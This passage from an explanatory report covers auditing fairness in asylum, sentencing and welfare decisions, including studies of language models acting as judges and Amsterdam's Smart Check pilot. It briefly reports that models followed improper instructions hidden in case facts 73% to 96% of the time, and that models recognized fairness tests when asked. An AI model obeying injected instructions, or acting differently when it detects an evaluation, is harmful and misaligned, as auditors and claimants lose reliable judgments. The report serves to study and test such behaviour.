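Other agencies followed. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and that the housing department proposed in January 2026 to eliminate its disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact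 rule in July and will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, makes the fullest legal argument for the retreat in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). The opinion concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

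The opinion keeps the three steps but makes each harder for the worker. Evidence must show that the practice itself caused the gap. Employment practices count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and the worker must prove that an alternative would be equally effective. On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court said Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not only with motives.

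In a reply summarized by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders argue that the opinion relies heavily on one justice's concurrence in the New Haven case and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute.

For decisions without ground truth, the change in presumption matters most. An employer that couldn't show its test was related to the job could lose under the older approach, but under the new one it wins if neither side has good evidence. Missing labels then hurt the person who complains, although the employer is usually the one who can collect them.

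As of December 2026, the retreat has changed federal enforcement much more than the statute. The June opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind courts, and workers can still sue under Title VII. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says disparate impact liability will also survive without the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review notes that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

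People who complain about public services are in a worse position. Only agencies could enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules, so when an agency repeals its rule, nobody else can bring a case under it. A state court system or police force funded by the Justice Department no longer has to answer to the department for unintended racial disparities under those regulations.

### What parity tests still offer

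Parity tests require only decisions and group membership, though data on group membership can be missing, as it was for race in the IRS's records. American employers may soon have to report less of this information. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes a plan to drop a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies file annual reports on the makeup of their workforce.

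The tests are also hard to manipulate through labels. When biased rulings serve as labels, they can distort any error rate calculated from them, but as Raghavan and Kim point out, a comparison of selection rates is unaffected because it doesn't use labels. They add that pressure to reduce a gap can lead firms to look for an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, and such models often exist.

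The Office of Legal Counsel's objection about quotas is strong when a bad ratio is enough to lose a case, or when an agency makes equal rates its target. An asylum office that set out to equalize grant rates by nationality would have to break the law. The objection is much weaker when the asylum office only has to give its reasons for a gap.

A little arithmetic shows how much those reasons have to explain. Rearranging the earlier formula for a program that copies a tribunal's rulings gives, for an office that is equally accurate for both groups,

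gap in valid claims = gap in grant rates/(TPR − FPR).

Suppose the asylum office in the example grants 80% of valid claims (TPR) and 10% of invalid ones (FPR). To produce its 19-point gap in grant rates, about 53% of the men and 26% of the women must have had valid claims, a difference of 27 points. Even if the office made no mistakes, the shares of men and women with valid claims would have to differ by 19 points.

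The office can answer that most of the women came from country X, where few people face persecution. A lawyer can then check this claim about X against country reports and the office's own decisions, including those on forced marriage.

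## Testing consistency between deciders and between altered case files

An asylum office may have a good explanation for the gap between its grant rates for men and women and still give opposite answers to two women with the same claim. Group rates would not reveal this inconsistency, which violates the old legal principle that courts should treat like cases alike. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, is a mathematical version of that principle.

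An auditor can test the principle without knowing any correct outcomes. One way is to compare how different judges decide similar cases. Another is to run an altered-file test, in which the auditor changes one legally irrelevant detail in a case file, such as the defendant's religion, and checks whether the decision changes.

### Comparing judges on similar asylum claims

Raman and colleagues compared judges using 5,975,440 American immigration court proceedings from 1980 to January 2022. They rejected group parity because grant rates should differ by nationality. But they did expect judges to reach similar results in similar cases, because the Board of Immigration Appeals' precedents bind every immigration judge.

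Two cases counted as similar if the applicants had the same nationality and the same court decided both cases within the same five-year period. The data don't include the merits of the claims, so a journalist who fled death threats and a compatriot who came to find work would count as similar if the same court decided their cases in the same period. The definition also leaves out legal representation, although 26.3% of people with a lawyer won asylum and only 2.7% of people without one did.

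For each of a judge's cases, Raman and colleagues calculated how often other judges had reached the same result in similar cases. The average over all the judge's cases is the judge's cohort consistency score. Within one set of similar cases, if the judge grants a share g and the other judges grant a share h, the score works out as

cohort consistency = g × h + (1 − g) × (1 − h).

Suppose the other judges deny 80% of claims, so h is 0.2.

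| Judge | Grant rate | Cohort consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Denies everyone | 0% | 0.80 |
| Grants at the average rate | 20% | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| Grants half | 50% | 0.50 |
| Grants everyone | 100% | 0.20 |

A judge who denies every claim without reading the files gets the highest consistency score. A judge who grants 20% of claims scores 0.68 whether those are the strongest claims or a random selection, because the score never compares two decisions on the same claim. Siding with the majority raises the score, so in a court that granted most claims, a judge who granted every claim would score highest.

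In the published results, too, judges who granted asylum more often generally had lower scores (a correlation of −0.82). Women averaged 0.767 and men 0.804, a difference Raman and colleagues connect to earlier findings that women grant more claims. The overall average was 0.79, only slightly above the 0.78 that judges would score if they granted claims at random at the overall rate of 12.9%.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that places where asylum is rarely granted, such as El Paso, get high scores whether or not the denials are right. They still suggest using low scores to find judges who may need training or supervision. In most courts, that would direct attention to the judges who grant the most claims. An auditor would do better to use the grant rates themselves, which at least give a lower bound on how often judges disagree.

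### What the 58.54% measures

In the study's best-known result, two scores explain 58.54% of the variation in asylum decisions. Raman and colleagues conclude that decisions depend mostly on politics and the judge rather than on the merits of the case.

The two scores are cohort consistency and partisanship. Partisanship compares a decision with similar cases decided when a different party held the presidency or in states that voted differently, and is the share of those cases that had the opposite result.

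Both scores are calculated from the decision they are supposed to explain. Suppose judges grant 20% of claims under every president and in every state, so politics has no effect. Each granted claim then has a partisanship score of 0.80, because 80% of the comparison cases were denials, and each denied claim has a score of 0.20. A program given only these scores could identify every decision and would "explain" 100% of the variation.

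The 58.54% is an R², the share of variation that a model's predictions account for. Here it partly measures how well the scores reveal the decisions being predicted. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, but their conclusion doesn't take it into account. The figure also can't show that the merits matter less, because the data contain no information on them. It shows little about individual judges either. Cohort consistency alone predicted 87.0% of decisions correctly, slightly worse than the 87.1% from always predicting denial.

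A researcher could instead measure the effect of politics by predicting decisions from facts known beforehand, such as the president's party and the judge's identity.

### Giving several deciders the same file

Comparing decisions on an identical file avoids having to define similarity, but it is hard to arrange with working judges. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes recruiting them as impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. It instead trains a separate model on each judge's past rulings. An auditor could give the same file to several of these models, but any difference in their answers might reflect prediction errors rather than real differences between the judges.

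*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average, which the study used as a benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence.

That benchmark has a good mathematical justification, because the average of a group's sentences can never be further from the correct sentence than the individual sentences are on average. If three judges impose four, six and eight years and the correct sentence is four, the judges are off by two years on average, and so is their six-year average. But a model that always imposes six years is further from the correct sentence than the judge who chose four. And if all the judges add a year for defendants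 from one ethnic group, a model that matches their average will add it too.

### Changing one detail in the file

Altered-file tests suit language models particularly well because a model can read each version of a case in a separate session. People remember a case they have already read, so researchers who test people have to give different versions to different people. Results from models are also becoming more relevant to real cases. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on an April 2026 lecture by the legal scholar Eric Posner.

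*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such tests. It uses 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 labels, which are details that shouldn't affect the sentence. Some labels describe the defendant or the victim, such as their sex, ethnicity, wealth or religion. Others describe the judge, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 values between them, so each judgment has 161 versions, or 177,100 in total.

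Each model was told to act as a judge applying Chinese law and give a sentence in months. The researchers tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized. For the main results, they used 15 models with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are.

They first measured how often the output changed when a label changed. The study gives the average as over 15% of judgments in one sentence and around 18% in the next. They then tested whether the changes had a consistent direction, using the equation

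ln(sentence + 1) = effect of the label + effect of the judgment + random error.

The second term gives each judgment its own baseline, so a murder case is compared only with other versions of the same case. The logarithm stops a few very long prison sentences from dominating the result.

The researchers tested 96 label values for each model at the 10% significance level. If no label had a real effect, about ten would be significant by chance, and sixteen or more would be significant less than 3% of the time if the tests were independent. The tests aren't quite independent, since "female" and "non-binary" are both compared with the same "male" files. Still, 14 of the 15 models had more significant labels than chance could easily explain.

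Women generally received shorter sentences where the defendant's sex mattered, and defendants from rural areas generally received longer ones where household registration mattered. Both patterns match earlier research on human judges. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. These counts show that the effects are widespread, but don't measure how many months they add to sentences.

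Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' real ones also tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits. None was close enough to use, because the models' sentences differed from the courts' by about 65 months on average and were usually harsher.

Hu and colleagues' third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares how far the model's sentences are from the real ones in each group. It therefore needs labels in this report's usual sense, and it can miss obvious bias. In their hypothetical example, courts sentence both men and women to 150 months, while a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is off by 50 months for both groups, so the measure shows no imbalance. The altered-file test would reveal the 100-month gap.

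### Separating random instability from bias

When an altered case file gets a different result, the alteration may not be the cause. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes and asked leading models of the time which party should win. The models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, even at a temperature of zero. Some of the changes that Hu and colleagues counted could therefore have occurred even if nobody had altered the files.

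The direction of the changes helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose an auditor changes the applicant from a man to a woman in 1,000 files, and 150 results change. If 75 changes favour the woman and 75 favour the man, there is no sign of an overall bias. If 120 favour the man and 30 favour the woman, chance is a poor explanation. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, a simple test is

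z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

which gives 0 for the even split and 7.3 for the uneven one, far above the usual cut-off of about 2.

An even split could still hide bias. A model might favour women in family cases and men in political ones, and the two effects would cancel out. To detect this, the auditor has to run each version of each file several times. Suppose a model grants a certain claim in 60% of runs when the applicant is a man and 50% when the applicant is a woman. Two runs on the man's file will disagree 48% of the time and two runs on the woman's file 50% of the time, for an average of 49%. One run on each will disagree 50% of the time. The extra percentage point is the effect of changing the applicant's sex. In general, if the two versions have grant probabilities p and q,

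disagreement between versions − average disagreement between reruns = (p − q)².

Here (0.6 − 0.5)² is 0.01. Because the difference is squared, effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. One pair of answers reveals little in this example, since two runs of the same version differ almost as often as a run of the man's version and a run of the woman's. Even 100 runs of each version would not reliably detect the ten-point gap in this one file, though 1,000 would.

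Results from only a few runs can be very misleading. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran each version of an employment discrimination case ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average award was $74.5 million against a prestigious company and $24.3 million against an ordinary one. Its awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary company total only $243 million. Without that award, the average against the prestigious company falls to about $47 million, and the ratio between the two averages drops from 3.1 to 1.9.

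Some researchers also reduce the noise by matching the random numbers a model uses across runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, compares each altered patient with a white male patient in the same case and starts both runs from the same random seed.

Rerunning a program on the same case doesn't show whether its answer depends on chance in its training. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two programs trained on the same rulings can disagree about borderline cases even if each always repeats its own answer. An auditor can test for this by training, say, 20 copies. If 19 give the woman a longer sentence than the man, the cause is probably the data or the training method. If ten give her a longer sentence and ten a shorter one, the difference in any single copy is probably due to chance.

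A court would use only one copy, however. If that copy happens to be harsher on women, every woman sentenced with it faces the same disadvantage, which is a bias against them even if it arose by chance. Retraining helps to find the cause, but an auditor still has to test the copy in use. Outsiders usually can't retrain commercial models and can only compare the versions on sale.

Random instability can also make a biased model look fair. Hu and colleagues found fewer labels with statistically significant effects in models whose outputs changed more often, and fewer at higher temperatures. Suppose a label adds two months to a sentence, with a standard error of 0.8 months, which is a significant effect. If extra randomness doubles the standard error to 1.6 months, the effect is no longer significant, even though the label still adds two months.

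### Results from newer models

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models as jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu kept the basic facts of each case fixed and varied the defendant's background, the defendant's statement in court and the ideology assigned to the simulated juror. Emotional statements sometimes led to harsher verdicts. The juror's ideology also strongly affected verdicts, which is a failure of consistency between deciders because the facts were the same. A change caused by the statement is harder to judge, since jurors may legitimately consider what a defendant tells them.

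The tests closest to benefit decisions concern charitable aid. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) has models allocate aid between claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report that on this benchmark the same models favoured minority claimants when rating claimants one at a time but penalized some minority claimants when ranking claimants side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five newer models and changing only the applicant's name. They found no statistically significant difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for multiple testing. In hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest in the aid study, but their lending and triage tests weren't sensitive enough to do so.

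A repeat of the original aid test found differences in the same direction as before, but they could have been due to chance. So the newer models may be fairer in these tasks, but the results don't show whether they would decide welfare or asylum cases fairly.

Another problem is that models can recognize the test. The models always ranked four applications as equal when they differed only in names suggesting different races. When asked the purpose of such a request, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications as equal whenever the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings may reflect identical qualifications rather than recognition of the test.

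Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications and balancing the names across the quality levels. The models then stopped giving ties. List order affected these rankings at least as much as race did, and first-listed candidates gained about a tenth of a position.

Disguising a test makes it easier to make mistakes. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black applicants' ratings appeared to be 0.32 points lower when the instructions were worded differently. This was actually because the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

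### Checking that the law makes a difference

A judge who denies everyone would pass any test that changes only irrelevant details in a case file, and would also get the best cohort consistency score. Auditors therefore also need to change details that should affect the result.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested consistency both between deciders and between altered case files. They gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy somewhat influenced the human judges.

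*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models depend on the legal authorities they cite by replacing the statute or precedent with an unrelated one while keeping the facts the same. The verdict often stayed the same. The five main models were much more likely to follow an improper instruction hidden in the case facts, which they did 73% to 96% of the time. A model like this could pass a test that changes the defendant's race and still not be applying the law it cites.

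Whether a decider should ignore sympathy depends on the law. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with judges, other lawyers and laypeople in six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. The models were much more consistent than the people. But when told to follow the law, they largely ignored whether the result was just, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. If a statute lets a judge consider hardship, a model that never considers it is failing to apply the statute, even if its decisions are consistent.

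### Objections and replies

Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that decisions are correct, because the same error can be made in every case. An office that refuses every claim based on forced marriage would pass a test that changes the applicant's religion, since it would refuse both versions of the claim. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that models were more consistent than human jurors but still biased, particularly against white defendants.

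Failing an altered-file test is much stronger evidence. If every case has one right answer, at least one decision in each reversed pair is wrong, just as when two judges disagree, so 150 reversals in 1,000 pairs mean that at least 150 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong. The test also works in open cases, where either result is lawful but the choice shouldn't depend on the applicant's race.

A second objection is that someone has to decide which cases are alike and which details are irrelevant. Similar wording isn't enough to make cases alike, as the text clustering of Canadian refugee decisions showed. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that ChatGPT showed stereotypes about nationality when making immigration decisions. In an asylum case, though, changing the applicant's nationality changes the claim. By contrast, *TriBench-Ko* (2026) has models decide whether a statement about a Korean judgment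 is true, and a party's nationality shouldn't affect that answer unless the statement is about nationality.

Lawyers can settle many of these questions in advance. Hu and colleagues left out bribery and similar offences when they varied the defendant's occupation, because an official's position can be part of the crime. Some of their other choices are more debatable. The level of the court was among the labels with the most bias, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model might use the court's level as an indicator of how serious the offence was. That would still be a mistake if the file already gave all the facts, but it would differ from prejudice against a group. Auditors can publish their list of irrelevant details and report the results for each one, so that readers can set aside any detail they disagree about.

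The hardest objection to altering case files is that race and sex affect other facts in the file, such as where people live, how police treat them, what work they do and what dangers they face. Suppose a welfare tool flags everyone in one district and no one else, and 60% of group B and 10% of group A live there. Changing the group recorded in a file never changes the result, so the tool passes the test even though it flags group B at six times the rate of group A. Changing "woman" to "man" in a claim about forced marriage can also make the story so unusual that the decider reacts to its strangeness rather than to the claimant's sex.

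Names raise a similar problem because they also suggest social class, as Vohra and Ravikiran point out. They add that their results may not apply to race conveyed through dialect or photographs. An auditor can change several related details together, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, but then can't tell which of them caused a difference in the decision. A complete test would need a theory of how the person's whole life would have differed if they were of another race, and researchers are unlikely to agree on one.

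The narrow test still checks whether the decider treats a person differently because of the trait itself. Under American law, this is disparate treatment, and it is forbidden in many settings where unequal group rates alone are not enough to win a case. To assess the rule about the district, an auditor needs the group rates of 60% and 10%.

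## Re-checking a sample of cases: sample sizes and Amsterdam's welfare pilot

To find a mistake that an office makes consistently, someone has to decide some of its cases again, independently of the first decision. This is called re-adjudication. It gives an auditor labels that the records lack, but the quality of those labels depends on which cases the auditor picks and who decides them.

### Choosing the cases and the reviewers

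Flagged cases take the least extra work to check, because the office has to investigate them anyway, but checking only those cases leaves recall and the false positive rate almost unknown. If a tool flags 500 of an office's 10,000 claimants and reviewers find that 300 of those flags were right, the tool's recall could still be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

Even a small random sample of the other 9,500 cases helps to estimate recall. If reviewers check 200 of them and find four ineligible people, the true share of ineligible people among the 9,500 is probably between 0.5% and 5%, which puts recall between 39% and 85%.

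A stratified sample takes a set number of cases from each part of the caseload. If the auditor checks 100 of the 500 flagged cases and 100 of the 9,500 others, each checked case represents five cases in the first group and 95 in the second. The auditor has to apply those weights when calculating error rates, or the tool will seem to miss far fewer people than it does.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) draws a sample of this kind to monitor a model used to detect fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, without seeing the risk ratings or being told that a model chose the cases. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. If the comparison sample were unweighted and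 half high-risk, that ratio couldn't exceed 2, so DWP must have weighted the two halves or compared the model with something else.

Hiding the first decision matters because a reviewer who knows a file was flagged may look for reasons to agree. Removing the flag from the file isn't enough if the office sends only flagged files for review, because reviewers can work out that every file was flagged. Mixing in low-risk files prevents this.

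When few people are ineligible, even a careful reviewer's occasional mistakes can badly distort the estimate of a tool's recall, the share of ineligible people it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants are ineligible, and a tool flags 70 of them along with 70 of the 900 eligible people. Its recall is 70%. A reviewer who gets 5% of cases wrong will identify 95 of the ineligible people but will also mark 45 eligible people as ineligible. The tool flagged about 70 of these 140 people, so its recall appears to be 50%.

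If three reviewers judge each case separately and the majority decides, the error rate drops to 0.7% and the measured recall rises to 66%. The office can get the same result with fewer reviews by using a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which would happen in 9.5% of cases.

This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Three officials who learned from the same manual that a forced marriage is never persecution will all refuse a claim based on one. In asylum cases, a split vote may also mean the law leaves the case open. An auditor should therefore keep each reviewer's vote as well as the majority's answer.

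### How many cases a comparison needs

Recall depends only on the people who are truly ineligible, and a random sample may contain few of them. If two groups have recalls r₍A₎ and r₍B₎, and the samples contain m₍A₎ and m₍B₎ ineligible people, the 95% margin of error for the gap in recall is about

1.96 × √[r₍A₎(1 − r₍A₎)/m₍A₎ + r₍B₎(1 − r₍B₎)/m₍B₎].

Checking 200 random cases per group can be too few to compare recall between groups. If 10% of claimants are ineligible, each sample contains only about 20 of them. With recall near 70% in both groups, the 95% margin of error for the difference in recall is 1.96 × √(0.21/20 + 0.21/20), or 28 percentage points either way, so an audit that found identical recall could not rule out a true gap of 25 points.

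| Random cases checked per group | Ineligible people among them | Margin for the gap in recall | Margin for the gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 28 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13 points | 2.5 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 9 points | 1.7 points |
| 6,500 | 650 | 5 points | 1.0 point |

The last column assumes a false positive rate of about 8%, as in the example with 1,000 claimants. Its figures are much smaller because 90% of the sample counts towards that rate. An office with a limited budget can therefore learn whether its tool wrongly flags eligible people at unequal rates long before it learns whether the tool misses ineligible people at unequal rates.

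Even 6,500 cases per group may be too few. An audit of that size has a margin of error of five points, so it would detect a true five-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly twice as many cases.

Choosing cases by their scores can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 25 of the 30 ineligible people the tool missed are among 160 claimants with scores just below the cut-off. The auditor could use about 20% of the checks on flagged people, 40% on people in that score range and 40% on everyone else. After weighting, about 3,300 checks per group would give the five-point margin, instead of 6,500. Splitting the checks equally between flagged and unflagged cases would make the estimate of recall less precise. It would widen the 28-point margin to about 31, because it takes checks away from the unflagged cases, where most of the uncertainty lies.

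### Small groups and the largest gap

Discrimination may affect only people who share several traits, such as women with a migration background. Dividing a sample by several traits can quickly leave very few people in some groups. FairBench's *Full reports*, part of the documentation for a fairness-testing program, divides a dataset of about 3,500 people by sex and race. One of the ten resulting groups has 1,458 people and another has one. The documentation suggests skipping groups with fewer than ten people, but even if a tool flags five people in a group of ten, the margin of error on its flag rate is 31 percentage points.

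Many audits report the largest gap between any two groups, and chance inflates that figure. Suppose a tool has 70% recall for every group, and the auditor has 20 ineligible people from each. The largest measured gap will average about 12 points with two groups, 24 with five, and 32 with ten. A city that tests more groups will therefore tend to look less fair.

Comparing the spread in recall estimates with what chance would produce is part of the remedy. With 20 ineligible people per group, chance alone gives the estimates a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the measured standard deviation across many groups is 12 points, the standard deviation of the groups' true recall is about √(12² − 10²), or 7 points.

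Another remedy is to find the worst-off group in one set of cases and measure its disadvantage in another. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) did this for a system that the Dutch education agency used to check whether students with a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. Officials had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the data, so the researchers compared flag rates instead of error rates. They used a program to search 80% of the main dataset for groups with unusual flag rates, then tested its findings on the other 20%. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Without it, an auditor who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

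The program found a group in which the agency's system had marked 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the two other groups. That gap was nearly inevitable, because the program had grouped students by the same three traits that determined their risk scores: type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The difference in migration background is more informative. An estimated 41% of students in the 50% group had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

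### Combining a few labels with many predictions

An auditor who can afford to re-check only a few hundred files may still be able to run a program over all of them. A language model, for example, could read every file and estimate the chance that the claimant is ineligible. Using those estimates as labels would bring back all the problems of proxy labels. Statisticians instead use the re-checked files to correct them:

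estimated rate = average prediction for all files + average of (label − prediction) in the re-checked files.

Suppose the model's predictions average 13% across 50,000 files. In a random sample of 500, they average 14%, but reviewers find that 11% of claimants are ineligible. The predictions are three points too high, so we subtract three points from 13% to get a corrected rate of 10%. This is lower than the reviewers' 11% because the sample happened to contain slightly more suspicious files than the whole caseload.

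Survey researchers have long used corrections like this, and machine learning researchers have recently developed them under the name "prediction-powered inference". If the predictions are suitably weighted and their correlation with the labels is ρ, the number of checks needed for the same margin of error falls by a fraction of about ρ², which is 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9. Recall requires two of these estimates, one for ineligible people whom the tool flagged and one for all ineligible people.

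Each group still needs its own random sample. If the language model overstates fraud among immigrants and the auditor uses one correction for everybody, the error will look like a real difference between the groups. The method also can't correct the reviewers' mistakes.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam had more time, money and goodwill than most cities that have tried to build a fair screening tool. It began designing its tool, Smart Check, in 2019. Until then, a caseworker screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening and send investigators fewer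 cases, with errors in a larger share of them.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

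Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", rather than whether the applicant had committed fraud or was even ineligible, and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that staff could interpret this subjectively. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with immigrants' paperwork, the model would learn the same pattern. The sample was also unusual in that more than half of the investigations carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

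Amsterdam used the false positive share, which it could calculate after checking only the flagged applications. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency.

The city went ahead with the project despite opposition from a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council wrote in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

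In its pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones the model flagged. Their findings had no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, men were 14% more likely than women, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

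The experts checked only applicants the model had flagged. For applicants it had not flagged, the analysis assumed that caseworkers were right to see no need for an investigation. If a caseworker and the model both missed a problem, the analysis would therefore have counted the model as correct.

### Which applicants the published figures describe

Lighthouse Reports published a full set of rates for the original model. The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the others. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who did not need investigating, and the remaining share is the base rate.

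| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied recall | 44% | 59% |

Lighthouse Reports had results for three datasets (past investigations, the pre-pilot and the pilot) but doesn't specify which one produced these figures. They probably came from the past investigations, because base rates of 47% and 60% fit those well and ordinary applications badly. A model that flagged a third of Dutch applicants and half of the others would also have been a strange candidate for a project meant to reduce investigations. However, 17.68% is 1.29 times 13.70%, which matches the 30% excess reported for the pre-pilot.

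If so, the false positive rate of 43.88% applies only to people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. Smart Check might have flagged a different share of all blameless non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam.

The figures may also be based on few people. The smallest group that could produce all four of the non-Dutch percentages has 345 members. In a group of that size, the model flagged 183 people, including 61 of the 139 who didn't need investigating. If the actual group was that small, the margin of error on the 17.68% is about four points, as large as the gap the city wanted to close. The 18-point gap in false positive rates is harder to attribute to chance.

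### Reweighting and the pilot

To remove the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 450 of 1,000 Western applicants and 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants in the data are labelled "investigation-worthy", an overall rate of 52.5%. Multiplying each labelled Western case by 52.5/45 = 1.17 and each labelled non-Western case by 52.5/60 = 0.88, with opposite adjustments for the cases without that label, gives both groups a rate of 52.5%. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate foreign nationality with errors. The city's actual weights adjusted the data in the same direction.

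In testing, the reweighted model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes, without anyone noticing.

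The pilot with real consequences ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Its bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

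Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Caseworkers went back to screening every application, although the city's analysis had found they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city promised a study of human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

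### Why the bias may have reversed

The reversal is partly due to a change of model. The original model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants in the pre-pilot, but the pilot used the reweighted version, which the city had deliberately adjusted in the opposite direction. This change doesn't explain why the pilot didn't reproduce the near-equality found in testing.

The cut-off of 0.56 explains the excess investigations well. In data where half the cases are investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case is investigation-worthy. If only 7% of ordinary applicants are investigation-worthy and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, but considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

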